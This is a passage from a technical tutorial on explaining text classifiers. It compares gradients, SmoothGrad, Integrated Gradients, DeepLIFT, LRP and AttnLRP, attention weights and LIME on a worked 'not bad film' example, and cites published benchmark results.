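"Film" has no effect, so its gradient is zero. At the full text, where *n* and *b* are both 1, the other gradients are

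- not: ∂*f*/∂*n* = −0.1 + 0.8*b* = +0.70
- bad: ∂*f*/∂*b* = −0.4 + 0.8*n* = +0.40

Gradient times input gives the same scores as the gradient alone, since both inputs are 1. These scores also equal the occlusion scores, because *f* is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so they double-count the effect of "not bad" in the same way.

In "bad film", where *n* is 0, the gradient for "bad" is −0.40. The gradient's norm is 0.40 in both texts, although "bad" lowers the probability in "bad film" and raises it in the other text.

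The equality with occlusion generally fails in real networks because their outputs are not linear in their inputs. Suppose the classifier used 3*n*² − 2*n*³ in place of *n*, and 3*b*² − 2*b*³ in place of *b*. These curves also run from 0 to 1 but are flat at both ends. The classifier would give the same probabilities for all eight texts, and occlusion would still score the words 0.70 and 0.40, but both gradients at the full text would be zero. Gradients depend on how the classifier behaves between real texts, for example when "not" is 99% present, and its outputs on real texts don't determine that behavior.

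### Saturation

Saturation occurs when the output flattens, making the gradient close to zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) illustrates this with *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU, a common component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, *f* also rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as *x* increases further. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the whole value of *f* comes from *x*.

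Part of the problem comes from converting the model's scores to probabilities. In a two-class model, this step multiplies every gradient of the log-odds by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.16 when *p* is 0.80 but only 0.001 when *p* is 0.999, so a very confident prediction has tiny gradients unless the user computes gradients of the log-odds instead.

Saturation inside the network is more serious because it can hide some tokens and not others. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a ReLU with a negative input passes back no gradient, even though its being off may carry information. They describe a similar problem in LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word and uses gates to control what it retains. A gate that is fully open or closed has almost no gradient, even when its position is crucial to the result.

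Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, constructed networks that gave identical classifications but had different amounts of saturation. Gradient-based methods produced visibly different heat maps for them. Heat maps differed even among three networks whose scaling values were within 0.001 of each other. Different explanations for two classifiers are therefore weak evidence that they classify texts differently.

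The usual sign of saturation is a confident prediction with near-zero gradients for every token. Explanation software can hide this by rescaling the scores so that the highest one always gets the strongest colour, so the raw values are worth checking. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives when the probability is at its peak and the gradient is therefore zero. These can show which features matter, but not in which direction. They are also zero if the output is completely flat.

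When saturation hides the influence of only some tokens, the explanation can look normal. One of Li and colleagues' networks correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients highlighted only the second clause. The same network labelled "though the plot is interesting" as positive when it stood alone, so the first clause must have decided the result. Deleting a few low-scoring words and rerunning the classifier is a quick way to check for this. If the log-odds change a lot, the gradients understated those words' influence.

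### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradients can also be large but unstable. Smilkov and colleagues added imperceptible noise to an image and recorded the gradient for one pixel as they added it. The gradient fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every version correctly. Sarpong and Commey call the extreme form of this instability gradient shattering and say that it is worse in deeper networks. In a text explanation, the likely signs of instability are high scores for scattered function words and punctuation, and a ranking that changes when the user replaces one unimportant word.

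SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ *g*(*x* + noise)

Here *m* is the number of copies, and the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. For images, noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Fifty copies require 50 forward and 50 backward passes, so for a short text SmoothGrad needs more computation than occlusion.

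For text, SmoothGrad adds the noise to the embeddings. Averaging the gradient vectors before taking a norm lets random fluctuations cancel, which they can't do if the norms are averaged instead, because norms are never negative.

The evidence for SmoothGrad mostly concerns how its maps look. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged them more coherent than maps from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. That supports plausibility, but they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be what the network uses. Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. Sarpong and Commey note that it effectively replaces the classifier with a smoothed version of itself. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs and introduce new noise into the result. The share outside the range reached 12.62% in one image experiment.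 This problem is harder to avoid for text, because only the embeddings in the vocabulary table are valid and practically no noisy copy matches one.

### Small steps that match no word

Even an accurate gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a token's embedding, whereas a writer can only replace whole words. The vectors between the embeddings of "bad" and "good" don't correspond to any words, and the classifier never received them in training. The gradient's L2 norm measures the effect of the tiny step that changes the output most, and that step may not lead towards any word. A high norm therefore shows that the output is sensitive at that token, but not that replacing the token with another word would change the label.

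Gradients can also estimate the effect of replacing one token with another. The estimate is the token's gradient multiplied by the difference between the new embedding and the old one, so one backward pass is enough to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement. Madsen and colleagues describe HotFlip, a method that uses gradients to find word swaps that make a classifier fail. However, the estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two embeddings, which are far apart, so the user should run the classifier on the best candidates to check them.

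### Jacobian Scopes and language models

A large language model can classify text if the prompt asks for a label, which the model then predicts as the next token. Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes score the tokens in such a prompt. The model's final layer turns a vector *y* into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Each Scope uses a direction in the space of *y* and scores each token by the L2 norm of the gradient along that direction, which requires one backward pass.

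- Semantic Scope uses the direction that determines the logit of one chosen token. It is the L2 gradient norm from the table above, under a new name.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to *y* alters the whole set of next-token probabilities most. Liu and colleagues need this detour because the obvious alternative fails. The distance between the old and new probabilities is zero, its minimum, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every token.
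- Temperature Scope uses the direction of *y* itself. The length of *y* controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, so the scores show which parts of the prompt affect the model's confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using a word-prediction task and a German-to-English translation task. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best Scope did significantly better than the best older method, though often by a small margin. On word prediction with the smallest Llama model, for example, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, Semantic Scope −1.30, gradient times input −1.28 and random choice −0.26, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients was clearly the best method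 in one combination.

All three Scopes give unsigned scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Scopes treat the network as linear around the input, so saturation can affect them too. The first few tokens of a prompt can also get inflated scores, because language models tend to direct attention there whatever the tokens are.

The tests did not include text classification, where Fisher Scope may offer less. If a classifier has two classes and a linear final layer, probability can only move from one class to the other. The Fisher direction is then the direction of the log-odds, and Fisher Scope ranks tokens exactly as the L2 norm of the log-odds gradient does.

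## Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and attention weights

A gradient describes the classifier at a single point, the full text, so saturation there hides a word's influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over many points between a baseline input and the text, including points where the output is still changing.

### From the baseline to the text

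Let *x* be the embeddings of the text and *x*′ those of the baseline. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. The attribution of the *k*th number in the embeddings is

IGₖ = (*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ₖ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and a token's score is the sum of the formula's values for all the numbers in its embedding. The formula resembles gradient times input, but it uses the average gradient instead of the gradient at the text, and the difference from the baseline instead of the embedding.

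In the running example, the baseline is the empty text, where *n* and *b* are both 0, and the line sets both to α. The gradient for "not" is then −0.1 + 0.8α and the gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8α. The average value of α is 0.5, so the scores are

- not: −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.30
- bad: −0.4 + 0.4 = 0
- film: 0

The Integrated Gradients scores add up to 0.30, the actual rise from 0.50 to 0.80, whereas the occlusion scores added up to 1.10. The difference comes from the term 0.8*nb*, which counts only when both words are present. Occlusion adds all of it to each word's score, while Integrated Gradients adds half. For "bad", that half cancels the 0.40 by which the word lowers the probability on its own, leaving a score of zero. Deleting "bad" still cuts the probability from 0.80 to 0.40, so the zero doesn't mean that the classifier ignored the word.

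The method also solves the saturation example from the previous section, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, which is multiplied by the distance from the baseline, 2, to give *x* an attribution of 1, the full output.

### Checking the number of steps

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so software approximates it with a sum:

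1. Divide the line into *m* equal steps.
2. Run the classifier forwards and backwards at the end of each step.
3. Average the *m* gradients.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between text and baseline, and add up the results for each token.

With ten steps, the running example uses α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. These values average 0.55 instead of 0.5, so "not" scores −0.1 + 0.44 = 0.34 and "bad" scores −0.4 + 0.44 = 0.04. The total is 0.38, but the output rose by only 0.30.

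Anyone can detect this error without knowing the exact integral. Completeness guarantees that the exact scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), which can be computed with two forward passes. Here the approximate scores miss that difference by 0.08, or 27%, which is too large. In this example the gap equals 0.8/*m*, so getting it within 5% takes 54 steps. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step would remove the error, because these gradients change at a constant rate along the line.

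*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and recommends adding steps until the total is that close. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The number of steps doesn't depend directly on the length of the text, so for a long review Integrated Gradients can take fewer model runs than occlusion. An accurate total doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because errors in the scores of individual words can cancel out and the baseline may be unsuitable.

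### What the axioms establish

The paper argues for the method using axioms, which are properties that its authors think every attribution method should have. They relied on axioms because they found that experiments couldn't distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input.

- **Sensitivity:** if the text and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A second part requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function doesn't depend.
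- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Completeness implies the first part of sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must account for the whole difference in output. Plain gradients fail this requirement because a feature's gradient can be zero where the output has saturated, even if the feature changed the output.

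Any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the text has these properties, but different paths give different scores. For example, adding "not" first and "bad" second gives them scores of −0.10 and +0.40, which also add up to 0.30. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Economists had already used the same formula to divide a project's cost among its participants.

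Sarpong and Commey point out that each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods in advance. The axioms support choosing the straight line over other paths more strongly than they support choosing Integrated Gradients over occlusion, which also satisfies implementation invariance but measures something different.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Every score is relative to the baseline. If the baseline in the running example had a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.50, the scores would add up to 0.10, and the same review would seem to contain little evidence for "positive". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero and no signal. For a two-class model this should mean log-odds near zero, since a probability near zero is a confident prediction of the other class.

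For images, a black picture is an obvious baseline. Text has no obvious equivalent, so researchers have tried three substitutes. The original paper used all-zero embeddings, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though it acknowledged that a zero vector isn't a valid input. Others used the padding token or the mask token.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask token. The padding token's embedding has had no training, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others, while the mask token has learned to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also favour the mask token but suggest the opposite problem with padding, that training may have changed its embedding. They measured a model's output on texts consisting only of one token or the other:

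| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

The mask baseline was close to neutral only for longer texts. For a three-word review like the running example, neither token would be a safe baseline without a check, which takes one run of the classifier.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. One common test, comprehensiveness, measures how far the predicted label's probability falls when the highest-scoring 20% of words are removed. Two papers ran this test on film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Integrated Gradients scored 0.248 with a padding baseline in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) and 0.445 with a mask baseline in Enguehard's paper. Gradient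 times input, which has no such baseline, scored 0.112 in both, so the two set-ups appear comparable.

### Points between words

Most points on the line don't correspond to any word, but the classifier's behaviour there still affects the scores. Suppose the classifier in the running example used *n*² in place of *n*. Each of the eight versions of the review would keep the same probability as before, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Integrated Gradients would score "not" +0.43 and "bad" −0.13. The total is still 0.30, but "bad" has changed from neutral to evidence against "positive", even though the classifier's output is unchanged for any text a person could write.

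Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. It searches the nearest neighbours of the original word's embedding for a suitable next word. It then adjusts any number in that word's embedding that falls outside the range between the original word and the baseline, and repeats the search from there. For DistilBERT on film reviews, this reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to about 0.23. The method beat Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

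That lead depended on the padding baseline. When Enguehard gave both methods a mask baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.445 on the DistilBERT test and the discretized version scored 0.384. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

The word-to-word path also makes the sum less accurate. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the discretized scores missed the required total by a median of 30% to 110% on sentiment tasks. Their variant places points evenly along the straight line and then moves each to a nearby word. This lowered the error to between 15% and 31%, about the same as for the ten-step sum in the running example. They report better results than Integrated Gradients, but their Integrated Gradients figures on this film-review dataset are identical to Sanyal and Ren's. With a mask baseline, Sinha Roy and Kundu's path scored 0.389,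 less than the 0.445 that Enguehard got with the straight line and the same kind of baseline. The improvement may therefore come entirely from the mask token rather than the path.

Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves every word towards the baseline at once, so the intermediate points are sentences in which every word is partly erased. Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients instead moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the others unchanged. It beat the ordinary method on most of the tests; with BERT on film reviews, for example, its comprehensiveness was 0.392 against 0.345.

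By completeness, the parts of one word's score add up to *f*(*x*) minus the output with that word masked, which is the word's occlusion score. The method then divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't affect their order. Apart from errors in the sum, Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore ranks words exactly as occlusion with a mask token does. In the running example, it would return to 0.70 and 0.40. The extra computation is hard to justify, because the method needs a full set of gradient steps for each word, while occlusion needs a single forward pass. Explaining 2,000 long film reviews with BERT took Enguehard about five days. Enguehard's results are better evidence for occlusion with a mask token than for a new gradient method.

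### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation in one small layer

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the many steps of integrated gradients. Each distributes the output itself back through the network, layer by layer, in a single backward pass.

In this example, a layer has two inputs, *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1. It calculates *z* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1 = 2, where the −1 is a constant called the bias. ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged, and the output is three times that, or 6.

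LRP divides the 6 in proportion to what each part contributed. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule for a linear layer as

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *R* is relevance, *z*ᵢ is the input, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight and *z*ⱼ is the layer's result. Software adds a tiny number, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the example:

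1. The output starts with a relevance of 6.
2. Only the ReLU feeds the output, so the ReLU receives all 6.
3. The ReLU has one input, *z*, and passes the 6 to it unchanged.
4. *z* is the sum of 4 from *x*₁, −1 from *x*₂ and −1 from the bias. Each receives its share of the 6, so *x*₁ gets 4/2 × 6 = 12, and *x*₂ and the bias get −3 each.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the layer's activations with those for a baseline. At the baseline, where both inputs are 0, *z* is −1 and the ReLU and the output are 0. Between baseline and input, *z* rises by 3 but the ReLU's output rises by 2, so DeepLIFT uses 2/3 as the ReLU's rate of change, where the gradient would use 1. Each input's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by the rates of change along the path to the output. This gives 2 × 2 × 2/3 × 3 = 8 for *x*₁ and 1 × (−1) × 2/3 × 3 = −2 for *x*₂.

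| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 12 | −3 | none | 9 |
| LRP | 12 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 8 | −2 | none | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | −2 | none | 6 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same result as DeepLIFT here because the ReLU switches on a third of the way along the line, so the average gradient is also two thirds of its final value. In deeper networks the two methods usually differ. LRP gives the inputs the same scores as gradient times input in any network built only from linear layers and ReLUs, so it also fails on the saturation example. The ReLU there outputs 0, so it receives no relevance and all of it goes to the bias, whereas DeepLIFT assigns *x* the full 1.

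DeepLIFT and LRP both violate implementation invariance, meaning that their scores can depend on how a network's calculation is arranged, even when the function it computes is the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* traces this to a failure of the chain rule, which lets backpropagation multiply rates of change from layer to layer. The rule holds for gradients but generally fails for the rates of change over large steps that DeepLIFT and LRP use.

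DeepLIFT has done poorly on text classifiers. In Sanyal and Ren's test on DistilBERT, its comprehensiveness was 0.053, below the 0.112 for gradient times input. With Enguehard's mask baseline, it reached 0.170, still far below Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT remains important mainly as the basis of Deep SHAP, which a later section covers.

### What Transformers break, and AttnLRP

The LRP rules above cover linear layers and simple activations such as ReLU. A Transformer also contains attention and normalization layers, which need their own rules.

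An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Both factors in each product depend on the tokens, so it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between them.

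Ali and colleagues' remedy of holding the attention weights constant, which later papers call CP-LRP, gives all the relevance to the values and leaves out how the classifier decided where to attend. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, include that part as well:

| Operation | Difficulty | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of weight and value | Both factors depend on the tokens | All relevance to the value | Half to each factor |
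| Softmax | Outputs are above zero even when all inputs are zero | Receives no relevance | Gradient times input; a bias term absorbs the rest |
| Normalization | Gradient times input loses almost all relevance | Treats the scaling factor as a constant | Same |

AttnLRP also splits the product of query and key in half. Its rule for softmax is

*R*ᵢ(in) = *x*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ(out) − *s*ᵢ Σⱼ*R*ⱼ(out))

where *x* stands for the scores and *s* for the resulting weights. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second 0. The first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to the bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax spreads its weight evenly when all scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. As a result,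 AttnLRP's token scores need not add up to the logit.

Arras and colleagues showed that software can compute both versions as gradient times input with small changes to the forward pass. For a product, the program splits the result into two equal halves and treats one as a constant. This halves the gradient without changing the output, which gives the rule in the table. On BERT, this approach ran almost twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

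The equal split makes scores depend on implementation in a new way. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the product is calculated as (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other factors receive 6 each. If it is calculated as 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 instead. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each factor 8 either way. The paper also compares two image classifiers that have identical outputs but multiply queries, keys and values in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

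*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods lost part of the total relevance because they assigned none to positional encodings, which give a Transformer information about word order.

### Tests of relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method, AttnLRP, on film reviews classified by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They removed tokens in order from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, Integrated Gradients 1.23, SmoothGrad 0.25 and gradient times input 0.12. Random scores gave −0.01.

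Results on other models are less one-sided. Arras and colleagues compared LRP (in the CP-LRP form) and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, which also divides up the logit but works forwards through the attention layers. They used sentences in which a language model had to choose a singular or plural verb, and checked whether one of the two tokens each method scored highest belonged to the verb's subject.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1B |
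|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |

Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the best method differed between model families. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb relied on the subject, which is likely but not certain.

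You et al. compared explanations of BERT with occlusion scores. On short film reviews, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about zero on both short and long reviews. You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disadvantage to its softmax rule, which did the most damage in the middle and later layers.

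However, their own removal tests show that agreement with occlusion is a questionable standard. The tests removed tokens from long reviews in the order each method ranked them, and occlusion separated important from unimportant tokens much less well (3.14) than AttnLRP (6.36) or CP-LRP (6.75). Long reviews are repetitive, and occlusion gives low scores to words that repeat one another, so a method can disagree with occlusion because it is better.

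*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to investigate real mistakes by language models in mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as agents. It explained the difference between the logit of the first wrong token and that of an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. Such clean pairs existed for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the task, and the explanations were informative in some of these cases but not in others. Finding an alternative to compare is easier for a text classifier, because its possible labels are known in advance, but some explanations may well still be uninformative.

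### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, since the classifier calculates them anyway. Each weight shows only how much of a token's value vector enters the sum, so it isn't an importance score, though it looks like one because the weights are positive and add up to 1 for each token. For example, if a token has a weight of 0.9 and its value vector would add 0.1 to the logit at full weight, it contributes 0.09. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector that would add 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much.

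Jain and Wallace opened the main dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent text models, which read a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient and occlusion scores. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also shuffle the weights or construct very different ones with little effect on the prediction. They argued that if two contradictory sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

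Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. A model's attention weights and other layers develop together in training, so weights that didn't come from training reveal little about the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to reach the same predictions with different attention. They also transferred weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately, where the learned weights worked better than the contrived ones. On some datasets, uniform weights did about as well as learned ones, so those datasets couldn't settle whether attention explains predictions. They added that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

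The two papers partly addressed different claims. Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence supports the view that attention weights carry information the model has learned, but it doesn't establish that the largest weight marks the most influential word. Madsen and colleagues likewise attribute the conflicting findings to different measures of interpretability.

Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that most people who display attention weights want to know which input words mattered for a prediction, which is what saliency methods were designed to show. Attention weights describe one stage of the calculation, whereas gradients and relevance propagation trace all of it from output to input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had made a similar point about recurrent models, in which a word can also influence the result through the network's memory. In a Transformer, the vector at each position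 contains information from other words after the first layer, so a high weight on the position of "film" may reflect the effect of "not".

Attention rollout is meant to correct for this mixing. It multiplies the weight tables of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the output. It still leaves out the values, and it has mostly done poorly in tests on text. In Achtibat and colleagues' test on film reviews, it scored −0.64, worse than random. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients adds information about the chosen label that the weights lack, and a version that does this scored 1.61, above Integrated Gradients.

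Plain attention weights did better in a 2026 test. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues explained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on film reviews, factual sentences and questions about a passage. They measured how the probability of the correct answer changed when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, and when they kept only those tokens. They combined the two effects into one score, where higher is better.

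| Method | Film reviews | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 30.17 | 28.09 | 74.78 |
| Mean attention | 11.53 | 19.21 | 72.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.12 | 14.57 | 61.61 |
| Attention rollout | 7.14 | 2.46 | 28.85 |
| Gradient times input | 1.69 | 8.69 | 29.15 |
| Random | 1.49 | 8.56 | 1.75 |

The average of the last token's attention weights beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks, though only narrowly on film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues' own method, which traces the chosen answer back through the network and uses AttnLRP's treatment of softmax, ranked first on all three. The comparison did not include AttnLRP itself. Averaged attention can be a reasonable quick guide to which words a large model used. But the weights are the same whichever label the user wants to explain, so, like gradient norms, they can't show which label a word supported.

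## LIME, a simple model fitted around one text

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the classifier on thousands of shortened copies of one text, then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to approximate the classifier's output on those copies. The surrogate has one coefficient per word, and these coefficients are the explanation. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method's many variants.

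### The algorithm

For a text with *d* distinct words, LIME works as follows:

1. Represent each copy of the text as a row of *d* ones and zeros, where 1 means that the word is present and 0 that it is absent.
2. Draw a number *s* at random between 1 and *d*, pick *s* words at random and delete them. If "good" occurs ten times and the draw includes it, all ten go.
3. Run the classifier on the shortened copy and record the probability of the class to explain.
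4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Give each copy a weight that falls as more words are missing.
6. Choose at most *K* words to appear in the explanation.
7. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of those words, counting errors on heavily weighted copies more.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

ξ(*x*) = argmin [ L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) ]

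where *f* is the classifier, *g* is a candidate surrogate, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the text, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ω is zero if *g* uses no more than *K* words and infinite otherwise. L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *z* is a shortened copy, *z*′ is its row of ones and zeros, and π(*z*) is its weight. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so the method in the original paper selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected words by ordinary least squares.

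The original LIME method and its software fit a linear model to the classifier's probabilities, so a coefficient is a change in probability, and the surrogate can predict values below 0 or above 1. Some later papers describe the surrogate differently. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) gives logistic regression as an example.

The weight depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. The software measures the cosine distance between a copy's row and a row of ones, which equals 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*), and converts it to a weight:

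π = exp(−distance² / (2 × 0.25²))

A copy missing a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has 0.02. The "local" model is therefore fitted over a wide area. Half-deleted texts strongly influence the result, although classifiers are much less accurate on them than on complete texts.

A word's coefficient predicts how much deleting the word would change the classifier's probability. In an example that comes with LIME's source code, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", and the coefficients of "Host" and "NNTP" are 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and it does, according to the accompanying text. Anyone can check their own explanation this way with one more query to the classifier.

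### Defaults that affect the result

The table gives the defaults for text in LIME's current documentation and in its source code.

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 5,000 | Includes the full text once |
| Kernel width | 25 | Equals 0.25 in the formula above, because the code multiplies distances by 100 |
| Words in the explanation | 10 | The limit *K* |
| Word selection | Depends on *K* | Up to 6 words: add the most useful word, one at a time; above 6: fit all words and keep those with the largest coefficients |
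| Surrogate | Ridge regression, penalty 1 | Least squares with a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero |
| Repeated words | One feature | Deletes every occurrence together |
| Class to explain | Number 1 | The second class, since counting starts at 0 |
| Random seed | None | Each run draws different copies |

It is easy to overlook which class LIME explains by default. In a two-class sentiment model, it is usually "positive", even when the model predicts "negative". In a model with five classes, it may be a class with almost no probability, and the explanation then describes small changes in that negligible probability. Users can ask the software to explain the most probable classes instead.

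The software splits text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore. "Don't" becomes "don" and "t", so the negation spreads over two features. Punctuation always stays in place. A user can supply a different splitting rule.

Treating every occurrence of a word as one feature suits classifiers that only count words. The documentation recommends turning this setting off for classifiers that use word order, which include BERT and most other neural networks. Each position then has its own coefficient, and the software replaces words with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. A tokenizer such as BERT's would probably split this string into several meaningless pieces. The user can choose another replacement, such as the model's own unknown token, which worked better than deletion in tests by Bastings and colleagues.

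With 5,000 queries per explanation, LIME uses far more than occlusion, which needs 301 for a 300-word review. The difference hardly matters for small models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a forest of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop in under three seconds. But 5,000 calls to a large model behind a paid interface can be expensive.

### "Not bad film" under the defaults

A three-word text has only eight versions, so the average result of the sampling is easy to work out. The table shows each version's weight and how often it should appear among the 5,000 copies.

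| Words left | Expected copies | Weight of each | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| not bad | 555 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| not film | 555 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| bad film | 555 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| not | 555 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| bad | 555 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| film | 555 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| none | 1,666 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

The weighted linear fit gives these coefficients:

- not: +0.37
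- bad: +0.07
- film: −0.14

The classifier ignores "film", yet LIME treats it as evidence against "positive", twice as strong as the evidence in favour from "bad". The sampling and the linear form together cause this. The sampling always deletes at least one word, so the full text appears only once. The two-word copies dominate the fit, and the only one without "film" is "not bad", with a probability of 0.80. The two with "film" have lost either "not" or "bad", and they average 0.25. Because "film" appears in the two-word copies only when "not bad" is incomplete, the surrogate attributes their low probabilities to "film".

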